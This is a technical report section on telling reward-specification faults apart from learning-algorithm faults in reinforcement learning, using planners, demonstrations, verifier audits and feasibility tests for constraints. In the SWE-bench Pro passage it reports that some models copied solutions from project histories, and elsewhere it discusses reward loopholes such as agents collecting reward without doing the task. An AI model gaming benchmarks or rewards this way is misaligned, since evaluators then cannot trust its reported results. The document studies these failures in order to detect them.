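The *effective horizon* generalises this property. It comes from a simple algorithm that chooses one action at a time. For each choice, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m episodes of random play, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. If there are A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

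H = k + log_A(m),

where m is the smallest number of random episodes that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and k is whatever depth makes H smallest. For example, if there are four actions and the algorithm succeeds by looking one step ahead with 16 random episodes for each action, H is at most 1 + 2 = 3. For an episode of T steps, the algorithm needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience in total.

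H can be far smaller than T. Over the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound for a task of that length is more than 10²⁵ steps of experience, but both PPO and DQN solved it in under 1.5 million. H depends heavily on the reward. It is about as long as the episode if only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, but it barely grows with the length of the episode if every correct action earns a reward. Both rewards can have the same optimal policy, so a perfect planner would find that policy with either, while a learner might find it only with the second.

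The +5 pit shows how estimating values with random play can mislead a planner. From the cell above the pit, stepping in gives a reward of 5. Moving towards the goal and then acting at random is worth less, because random moves often lead into a pit and take a long time to reach the goal. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore chooses the pit, and needs a deeper search to find the better route.

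Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon predicts training results better than earlier theoretical measures do. Its bound on the experience needed had a rank correlation with the actual amount of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would succeed within five million steps, using the cut-off that best fits the same data. Always guessing success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, so the advantage is smaller for DQN. The effective horizon predicted the effect of shaping less well. Across 77 shaped versions of the gridworlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

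Once planning has shown that the reward is sound, the effective horizon helps diagnose why training failed. If it is long, failure is unsurprising, and better exploration or a reward that is easier to learn from may help. If it is short, bad hyperparameters or a bug become more likely. The effective horizon is weaker evidence than the planner's result. It ignores a network's ability to generalise between similar states and is hard to calculate without the full table of states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to environments that involve chance.

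### Planning in a physics simulator

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so enumerating their states soon becomes impossible. A simulated humanoid with 22 degrees of freedom needs 44 numbers to describe its position and velocity, and allowing just ten values for each would give 10⁴⁴ states. Trajectory optimisation avoids this enumeration by planning only from the robot's current state. In model predictive control (MPC), one version of this method, the planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over a short period, called the planning horizon. It applies the first action, measures the new state and searches again. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the same method can test a reward function.

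*Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization* (Tassa, Erez and Todorov, 2012) used MPC to make such a humanoid get up off the floor from arbitrary poses. The planner looked half a second ahead and ran seven times slower than real time on a standard PC. Tassa and colleagues stress that a designer can work quickly this way, because any change to the cost function shows up in the robot's movement at once. Methods that compute a policy in advance need new data or heavy computation before the designer sees the effect.

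Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022) turned the approach into MuJoCo MPC, an open-source program described in *Predictive Sampling* that runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator. The user adjusts the weight of each cost term with a slider while the simulated robot moves. In the paper's examples, each plan update takes 1 to 20 milliseconds. The program's simplest planner creates variants of the current plan by adding random noise, simulates them all and keeps the best. Howell and colleagues list task design among the program's uses, where the designer gets the behaviour right in MuJoCo MPC and then rebuilds the task in another framework.

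These planners are approximate, so the planner itself can cause a bad result. Howell and colleagues warn that these methods don't account for anything beyond the planning horizon and easily get stuck in local minima. If the planner's bad trajectory earns less reward than a known good trajectory, the planner missed a better solution, and its failure is no evidence against the reward function. If the bad trajectory earns more, the reward function ranks it above the good one, and poor search can't explain that ranking. A different good trajectory might still earn more than both.

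In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) studied HumanoidBench, a set of 27 simulated tasks that four learning algorithms had failed to solve satisfactorily. They ran MuJoCo MPC on three of the tasks, first with the benchmark's own rewards and then with extra terms for posture, balance and progress. With the benchmark's walking reward, the robot did well for two seconds, the normal length of an episode, but the median reward fell almost to zero when the run continued. With the extra terms, the robot kept earning the benchmark's maximum reward throughout.

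Meser and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's rewards are insufficient. But on all three tasks, the planner with extra reward terms also scored higher on the benchmark's own reward. The planner that used only the benchmark's reward had therefore missed better trajectories, so its bad behaviour doesn't prove that maximizing that reward would produce bad behaviour. On the walking and standing tasks it planned just 0.35 seconds ahead, which may be too short to include the reward lost by falling. Their criticism of the episode length is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how good the planner is. In a task where the robot pushes a box, the episode ends as soon as the box reaches its target, so a robot that throws itself at the box loses no reward by falling over afterwards.

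A short horizon can lead to the wrong diagnosis even when the planner searches every possibility within it. In the grid with the +5 pit, a planner that looks four steps ahead and replans after every move never finds the goal and ends in the pit. An engineer might then wrongly blame the reward. Looking five steps ahead is enough, because the planner finds the goal from the cell above the pit and avoids falling in. Tassa and colleagues note that adding an estimate of the value beyond the horizon reduces this problem. With the exact optimal values, looking one step ahead would be enough.

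### Running the planner on a reward known to be right

To tell whether a failure comes from the planner or the reward, an engineer can run the same planner on a second reward that is known to be right. Bakshi and Bose (2026) did this in *Goodhart in the Planner* for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two clips of robot behaviour a person would prefer. They planned in the true simulator so that errors in the dynamics couldn't cause a failure. They used the benchmark's own reward as the true reward, standing in for what the designer wants. Each planner started from a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The table gives average scores on the true reward under their strongest search setting, which puts the most weight on the plans that score highest on the reward in use.

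| Task | Imitation policy alone | Planner with the true reward | Planner with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 412 | 980 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer | 898 | 1,090 | 216 |
| Hopper | 502 | 396 | 356 |

On the first two tasks the planner works well with the true reward, so the learned reward is responsible for the collapse. In the drawer task, which used labels from one of the authors, the robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs with the learned reward but opened it in all 10 runs with the true reward. The reward model predicted 97% of held-out preferences correctly, so standard checks did not reveal the problem. Bakshi and Bose traced it to the 55 of 300 pairs of clips that the labeler couldn't tell apart, because the planner depended on the order of exactly those close pairs.

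On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, planning performed worse than imitation alone even with the true reward. Bakshi and Bose attribute this to the planning horizon of 20 steps, which is too short to account for later falls. The gap between 396 and 356 is also within the noise of the experiment. Without the run on the true reward, the drop in performance would have been attributed to the learned reward, when it came mostly from the planner.

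The drawer task also shows that a successful plan can give false reassurance. With a weaker search, the planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but with a stronger search it failed in all 20 using the same learned reward. The reward was flawed in both cases, but the weaker search didn't find the flaw. The same limitation applies to checks like the one in *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026), which trains a vision-based policy for a four-legged robot. A planner first optimises the task reward in simulation, and its trajectory becomes a reference for training only if it passes a success test that the researchers fixed beforehand. A pass shows that pursuing the reward can complete the task, but a stronger optimiser might still find a plan that scores higher and fails the task.

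### Hidden state and wrong models

A planner usually works from the full state, while the agent may observe much less. A planner that knows the charger robot's exact position always chooses correctly between the two identical-looking corridors. The trained robot has to guess, and better training would not help unless the robot could remember how it got there. The gap between the two policies looks like a learning failure, but the observations cause it. A good planned policy can therefore rule out problems with the reward, the termination rule and the discount factor, but the observations need a separate test.

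The planner's model also has to match the environment the agent trained in, including its bugs. In Irpan's story about the table that nobody had anchored to the floor, a planner running in the same simulator could have discovered that knocking the table over earns reward. If the engineer had written a separate model with a fixed table, the planner would have reached for the target as intended, and the learner would have looked at fault.

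Any simulator only approximates a real robot. Tassa and colleagues tested the effect of modeling errors by giving the planner softer contacts and longer time steps than the simulated humanoid had, and the humanoid still got up. Errors in a model learned from data can reduce performance more. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the true simulator with a learned model, the HalfCheetah planner's score with the true reward fell from 980 to 688. Both runs used the same reward and planner, so the whole drop came from the model.

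## Scoring expert demonstrations and known-good solutions

Planning needs a model of the environment and enough computing power to search it. Often an engineer has neither, but knows somebody who can do the task. The engineer can then compute the return of that person's attempt under the written reward and compare it with the agent's. This is quick because it requires no retraining.

### Ng's helicopter test

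Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, describes an engineer who builds a helicopter simulator, chooses a cost function and trains a controller to minimise the cost in simulation. The cost is the squared distance between the helicopter's position and the desired position. The controller turns out to fly much worse than a human pilot. If the simulator were accurate, the algorithm minimised the cost, and minimising the cost amounted to flying correctly, the controller would fly well. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be false, and Ng looks for the false one in two steps:

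1. Fly the controller in the simulator and on the real helicopter. If it flies well only in the simulator, the simulator is at fault.
2. If it flies badly in the simulator too, compare the cost of the human's flying with the cost of the controller's. If the human's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimise the cost. If the human's cost is the same or higher, the cost function is at fault.

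Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls the cost comparison the Optimization Verification test and restates it for rewards, using the example of autorotation, a landing with the engine off. If the pilot's trajectory earns more reward than the agent's, the engineer should work on the learning algorithm, and otherwise on the reward. The pilot doesn't have to be optimal, only better than the agent. The better performer doesn't have to be human either. Another version of Ng's slides applies the same comparison to two spam filters.

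### What a win for either side proves

Suppose a pilot lands a helicopter with the engine running and earns a return of 80. The table gives four situations that differ in the agent's return and the best return available.

| Pilot | Agent | Best possible | Ng's test points to | Actual fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 90, for a smooth landing | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| 80 | 60 | 120, for endless hovering | Algorithm | Both |
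| 80 | 100 | 120, for endless hovering | Reward | Reward |
| 80 | 100 | 150, for a perfect landing | Reward | Algorithm |

If the pilot scores higher than the agent and the agent could have flown the same way, this proves that the agent's policy isn't optimal for the written reward. The reward may still be wrong. In the second row, the engineer responds to the pilot's higher score by improving the algorithm, and the helicopter learns to hover instead of landing. Comparing the pilot's and agent's original trajectories didn't reveal that the reward favoured hovering over both. Finding that behaviour takes a search, such as the planning described above.

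If the agent outscores the demonstrator, the reward must rank a worse trajectory above a better one. Ng concludes that the reward needs work, but its optimal policy may still be good, as in the last row. In the grid with the +5 pit, the agents earned 4.00 by walking into the pit, while a demonstrator who wandered to the goal in 16 steps, twice as many as necessary, would earn only 3.56. The test would then attribute the failure to the reward, even though the reward's optimal policy already reaches the goal. If the demonstrator took 14 steps, they would earn 4.16, and the test would attribute the failure to the learning algorithm instead. The test can be run with a suboptimal demonstrator, but a clumsy demonstration makes a verdict against the reward much less reliable.

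The test supports a stronger inference in speech recognition, which *Machine Learning Yearning* uses to introduce it. Somebody says "I love machine learning" and the system outputs "I love robots". Only one transcription is correct, so if it scores lower than the wrong one, even a perfect search won't return it. Ng recommends running the test on every error and counting the causes. If the scoring function accounts for 95% of errors, a better search can remove only about 5%. This limit doesn't apply to helicopters, because there are many good ways to land and the pilot has demonstrated only one.

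### Scoring both sides under the same conditions

The two trajectories must also cover the same length of time. Suppose the pilot and the agent stay equally close to the desired path, but the pilot's recording lasts 60 seconds and the agent's episode lasts 30. The pilot's total cost is twice as high, so the test wrongly identifies the cost function as the problem.

The discount factor can also reverse the diagnosis. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the dock and the parcel, a human docks and the agent fetches the parcel. If the engineer adds up the rewards without discounting, the human scores 1 and the agent 0.2, so the algorithm appears to be at fault. But if the agent trained with γ = 0.85, the parcel is worth more than the dock, so the agent scores higher and the fault is in the specification.

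Differences in dynamics matter for the same reason. Wind can make a pilot score worse on the real helicopter than a controller does in a calm simulator, so the pilot should fly in the simulator as well. If the agent's environment is deterministic, the engineer can replay the pilot's recorded actions in it, which also confirms that the agent's set of actions allows the flight. Replaying doesn't equalise the observations, however. If the pilot can see the horizon and the controller receives only position readings, the pilot may score better because the controller is missing an observation, which is a fault in the specification.

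The test also assumes that the human did better on the task metric. A human pilot's landing may be smoother than the agent's but farther from the landing pad. If the designer cares more about landing close to the pad than landing smoothly, the agent should get the higher reward.

A difference between the pilot's and the agent's average scores may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot averages 80 and the agent 60, and gusts give both a standard deviation of 50 between flights. With five flights each, the standard error of the difference is about 32, so the pilot's lead of 20 could easily be luck. With 100 flights each, the standard error is about 7. Human flights are expensive, so there may be only a few, but comparing the best of them with the agent's average biases the test against the algorithm. Simulating the same gusts for both can remove some of the noise.

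### Comparing a parked car with a crash

Before training any agent, a designer can learn more about a reward by scoring several trajectories whose correct ranking is obvious. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It examines ten of the papers in detail, mostly through correspondence with their authors. For nine of those, Knox and colleagues could estimate the returns of a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

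This ranking doesn't prove that an optimal policy would crash. If the car can always reach its destination safely, a perfect learner might do so under all nine rewards. The ranking matters when every trip carries some risk of a collision, because the choice is then between accepting that risk and staying parked.

Knox and colleagues measured how each reward makes that trade-off. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

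G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving and staying parked then earn the same on average when the probability of a successful trip is p = 50/60, or five successful trips for every crash. On a 10 km route, if crashes happen halfway on average, that is one crash every 55 km. A car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving.

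Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver does in the United States. One of the nine comes from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world safety standards. Their calculations also leave out discounting, which they regard as an aid to learning and not as part of the task, although nearly all of the papers use it in training. This report treats the discount factor γ as part of the specification, so the discounted returns that the agents were optimising could rank some trajectories differently.

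One defence of weak collision penalties is that, under strong ones, a beginner crashes so often that it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest addressing the learning problem without changing the task, either by starting from a better policy or by using a temporary shaping reward that softens the penalty at first.

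Their other checks found more problems:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers. None of the eight that they studied in detail separated it from the true reward or gave a guarantee that it was safe. |
| Did the designers tune the reward by watching trained agents? | Yes in all eight papers whose authors described their process. |
| Does the paper fully describe the reward, discount factor, termination rule and time step? | Yes in 1 of 10. |

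Tuning a reward by watching trained agents mixes problems in the reward with problems in the learning algorithm, because the designer may be adjusting the task to suit one algorithm and one length of training. Only three of the eight papers with shaped rewards reported return, which makes the two hard to separate afterwards. Knox and colleagues point out that readers of the other five can't tell how much of the bad driving came from imperfect optimisation and how much from the reward.

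When a trained agent misbehaves, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated return of its trajectory with that of a copy in which only the bad behaviour is removed. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. This isolates the bad behaviour better than a comparison with a human's attempt, which may differ from the agent's in many other ways.

### A score for the whole ranking

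With more than a few trajectories, it helps to have one number for how well a reward matches a person's ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward and discount factor rank the same pairs by return. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)],

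where P is the number of pairs that both rank in the same order, Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders, X₀ is the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example uses the returns from the calculation above: 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a risky driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks the risky driver above the parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The four options make six pairs. The reward and human preferences agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

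The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, which limits its use in diagnosis. Here the one misranked pair determines whether a dangerous car should drive at all. A reward that misranked two different kinds of crash would also score 0.67 on a similar set, but its optimal policy might be good. A score of 1 doesn't prove that a reward is valid either, because the set may not include the behaviour that exploits it. If none of the ranked helicopter flights hovers, the coefficient can't reveal that hovering gets the highest reward. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend a varied set of trajectories, and generated theirs with agents partially trained on different rewards. In their test environment, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

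Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged, but only if the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. For the charger robot without shaping, docking from 5 steps away is worth 0.95 and docking from 15 steps away is worth 0.86. The potential used earlier adds 0.1 for every step of the starting distance, which raises the totals to 1.45 and 2.36 and reverses their order. The optimal policy hasn't changed, and the order reverses only because the two trips have different starts.

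Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for a small version of the grid with food and water. Given only the reward functions, the participants chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. With the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the rankings raised this to 95%. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so it was more consistent than a real expert's would be. The study counted a reward as "better" if agents trained on it performed better. That reward could have been easier to learn from instead of more faithful to the task, although averaging over three algorithms and many settings makes this less likely.

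In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. All 11 saw the returns for 15 pairs of trajectories and knew which trajectory in each pair the expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

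### Reference solutions and agents that do nothing

For language models, the demonstration is often a stored solution. A typical coding task consists of a software project with a bug, a description of the bug and a set of hidden tests. When the task is used for training, the model earns a reward if all the tests pass after its edit. The project's maintainers have usually fixed the bug already, and their fix is the reference solution.

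An engineer can then run two quick checks. The first is to score the reference solution, which should earn full reward. If it doesn't, the tests, the software set-up or the solution is broken, and the engineer can't learn anything from a model's failures on that task. The second is to run an agent that changes nothing. If it earns any reward, a model can collect reward without doing the task.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks from open-source Python projects, includes both checks. Each task has tests that fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks the company audited. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each audited task. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected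 other correct solutions. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

The reference solution passes such tests because programmers wrote the tests to go with it. In one task, the maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another task, the maintainers fixed three faults at once and tested all three, but the description covers only one. Checking the reference solution therefore shows that at least one solution can earn the reward, but not that the tests accept every correct solution, as a fair task requires.

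The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and flawed tasks are more likely to end up in such a group. If every other task were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, would be flawed. But the selected tasks are the ones that matter for diagnosis, because an engineer would be asking why the model fails on them.

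Another model's success doesn't prove that a task is fair either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model correctly recalled which software version introduced it. The model had probably learned this in training, and a model that hadn't could fail the same task even if it were better at programming.

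OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is higher because it also counts tasks whose tests are weak enough to accept incomplete fixes. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was weak tests. A task with weak tests can pass both simple checks, since the reference solution earns full reward and the unchanged code earns none.

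The best models already passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so some of the roughly 30% of tasks reported as broken can still be passed. Weak tests explain part of this, and models may also guess or remember details that the task description leaves out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

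### Correct answers that earn no reward

In mathematics tasks, the reward usually comes from a checker, a program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a stored one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a checker's false-positive rate as the probability that it rewards an incorrect response, and its false-negative rate as the probability that it rejects a correct one. Both errors are faults in the specification because they change which responses earn reward.

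*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models, judging independently, both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of these by hand and found that all but one were correct. The checker had most often rejected correct answers because of differences in wording, formatting or notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

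The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. It also differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. For example, a checker might accept 800 answers, all correct, and reject 200, of which 77 are correct. Then 38.5% of its rejections are wrong, but its false-negative rate is only 77 out of 877, or 8.8%.

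False rejections can still make a bad reward look like an exploration failure. Xu and colleagues trained models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem (eight here) and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. If all eight get zero reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight answers to 50% of the problems, while the language-model judges rejected all eight for 35%. The model had therefore found a correct answer to about three in ten of the problems that an engineer reading the training log would think it had never solved. Adding a small language model to re-examine rejected answers sped up learning and raised pass rates by up to 10%.

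A checker can reject even its own reference solutions. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, cites an earlier finding that one standard checker accepts only about 94% of its own stored answers. Xin also rewrote stored answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one popular checker in its default setting, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. These percentages don't predict error rates in training, because models don't produce all the variants equally often, but testing rewritten answers finds faults that testing a single reference solution would miss.

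Xin also tried answers that were off by one. Three of the checkers rejected them all. The fourth accepts any number within 0.01% of the stored answer, so it accepted them whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more and rejected them otherwise. Neither a reference solution nor an empty answer would have revealed this, so a checker's test set should also include near misses.

Replacing the rules with a language model can increase false acceptances. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two on 500 mathematics answers. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the stored answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. The language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the model o3 gave credit for a set of solutions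 that was only partly correct.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training runs with each kind of checker. The results were nearly the same when most answers were numbers or simple expressions, but differed widely when the answers were complex mathematical objects. An engineer who suspects the checker can therefore repeat a run with a different checker and the same learner, though both checkers might share a fault.

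The do-nothing check is still useful when the judge is a language model. For example, one of the 168 wrongly accepted responses miscopied the problem, which was a long sum, and the printed excerpt of that response ends in a row of empty answer boxes.

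## Checking whether the constraints can be met at all

A demonstration that stays within every constraint proves that the constraints are compatible. If nobody can produce one, the demonstrators may lack skill, or there may be no policy that meets all the constraints, in which case every learning algorithm will fail. Suppose the charger robot is 30 metres from the dock and has a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second and a time limit of 50 seconds. The trip takes 60 seconds at the speed limit, so the robot can obey either limit but not both. During training it would sometimes speed and sometimes arrive late, and an engineer could mistake this for an unstable learning algorithm.

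### Costs and budgets

The usual model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, describe the version with one constraint, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. With m constraints, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, Cᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of the i-th cost, and bᵢ is its budget. The totals below include a factor of 1 − γ, so a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1 whatever the discount factor.

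The constraints are feasible if at least one policy satisfies all of them at once. If none does, the specification has no optimal policy, and M(spec) in the two-gap equation doesn't exist. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) assigns an infeasible problem an optimal value of minus infinity.

### An exact test for small environments

With a known model and a manageable number of states, an engineer can test feasibility without training anything. The test searches over occupancy measures instead of policies. An occupancy measure x(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out the conditions that x must meet:

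- **Flow:** Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, where the last sum runs over all s′ and a′.
- **Budget:** Σ cᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i.
- **Sign:** x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The flow condition requires the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies this condition, and every x that satisfies it is the occupancy measure of the policy that chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

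All these conditions are linear, so they form a linear programme. Standard solvers either find a solution or establish that none exists. A solution gives a policy that meets every budget. If there is no solution, the solver can supply a certificate of infeasibility, a set of weights wᵢ ≥ 0 for which

min over π of Σ wᵢCᵢ(π) > Σ wᵢbᵢ.

Even the policy with the lowest weighted cost exceeds the weighted budget. No policy can therefore meet every budget, since one that did would also meet the weighted budget. Anyone can check this certificate with a single run of value iteration, because minimising one weighted cost is an ordinary planning problem.

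A delivery robot makes the same trip repeatedly and can go through either the loading bay or the packing hall. The staff in each place will tolerate it on at most 40% of trips. This is a CMDP with one state and two actions, which have costs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each budget is 0.4. If the robot takes the bay with probability p, its expected costs are p and 1 − p. The bay's budget requires p ≤ 0.4 and the hall's requires p ≥ 0.6. Either budget can be met alone, but no p meets both. Weights of 1 and 1 prove this, since every policy has a total cost of 1 and the budgets add up to 0.8.

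Whether the constraints can be met depends on which policies are allowed. If both budgets are 0.6, a robot that always takes the same route exceeds one of them, but a robot that chooses its route by coin toss meets both. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that satisfying several constraints sometimes requires mixing actions in this way. For designers who can't accept random behaviour, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an algorithm for deterministic policies and proves that the algorithm is always correct when it outputs "infeasible".

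Grontas and colleagues ran their own solver on a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles, where the agent had to cross between opposite corners and slipped to a random neighbouring cell 5% of the time. They set limits, or budgets, on path length and collisions. With a path budget of 0.9, equivalent to arriving after about 229 steps, collision budgets of 0.001 and 0.0002 were feasible but 0.00002 was not. When they also tightened the path budget to 0.6, or about 91 steps, the solver returned its closest compromise, in which the agent appeared to choose at random between heading for the destination by a route that wasn't safe enough and wandering around a safe part of the grid. Someone who saw only this behaviour might well have blamed incomplete training.

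The solver also computes the smallest shift in the constraints that would make the problem feasible. This shift is zero if and only if the constraints can all be met together. For the delivery robot, the shift adds 0.1 to each budget. On random problems with 5,000 states and 10 actions, the solver took 11 to 12 seconds. A commercial solver found slightly better policies but took between 72 seconds and nearly 13 minutes.

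### What conflicting constraints look like in training

Many constrained learning algorithms use Lagrangian training, which turns each cost into a penalty. The policy maximises J(π) − Σ λᵢCᵢ(π), where λᵢ is a penalty weight, and each weight changes according to

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η[Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ]),

where η is the step size. A weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes the idea as increasing the weight until the policy satisfies the constraint. If no policy can satisfy all the constraints, this never stops.

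With η = 0.1 and budgets of 0.4 each, the sum of the delivery robot's two weights grows by at least 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02 per update, whatever the policy does, so it is at least 20 after 1,000 updates. The table shows the weights for the bay and the hall when both routes earn the same reward and the policy always takes the route with the smaller penalty.

| Update | Route | Weights with budgets of 0.4 | Weights with budgets of 0.6 |
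|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bay | 0.06, 0 | 0.04, 0 |
| 2 | Hall | 0.02, 0.06 | 0, 0.04 |
| 3 | Bay | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.04, 0 |
| 4 | Hall | 0.04, 0.08 | 0, 0.04 |
| 1,000 | Hall | 10.00, 10.04 | 0, 0.04 |

The robot behaves identically in both runs, switching route at every update and always exceeding one budget. Budgets of 0.6 are feasible, so the fault in that run lies in the algorithm. Its policies meet both budgets on average, but no single policy meets both. Oscillation alone is therefore poor evidence that constraints conflict. Grontas and colleagues note that many safe reinforcement learning algorithms guarantee convergence only for the average of their policies, and that averaging neural networks isn't straightforward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) traces such oscillations to the penalty weight, which accumulates past violations and so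 reacts too late to changes in the policy.

Growing weights are better evidence, but a bad learner can produce them too. Suppose the budgets are 0.6 and the robot never tries the hall. The bay's weight rises by 0.04 per update and reaches 40 after 1,000 updates, about twice the total in the infeasible run. Some implementations also cap the weights, which can hide the growth altogether.

An engineer with a model can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the final weights prove that the constraints conflict. In the infeasible run, the weights are 10.00 and 10.04. The lowest weighted total for any route is 10.00, which exceeds the weighted limit of 0.4 × 20.04 = 8.02, so the constraints conflict. In the run that never left the bay, the weights are 40 and 0. The hall's weighted total is 0, within the weighted limit of 24, so these weights don't prove a conflict and the learner becomes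 the most likely cause.

Growing weights and certificates are connected through the linear programme's dual, a companion problem whose variables are a value for each state and a penalty weight for each constraint. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents the two problems side by side. By linear programming theory, the dual's objective can fall without limit when the budgets conflict, and Lagrangian training keeps lowering it by raising the weights.

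### Training on cost alone

When an environment is too large for a linear programme, the engineer can remove the task reward and train an agent only to meet the constraints. If the agent succeeds, the constraints are feasible, and any remaining difficulty comes from combining them with the reward. The agent has to meet all the constraints with one policy. If two delivery robots were trained separately, one to avoid the bay and one to avoid the hall, both would succeed even if no single policy could stay within both budgets.

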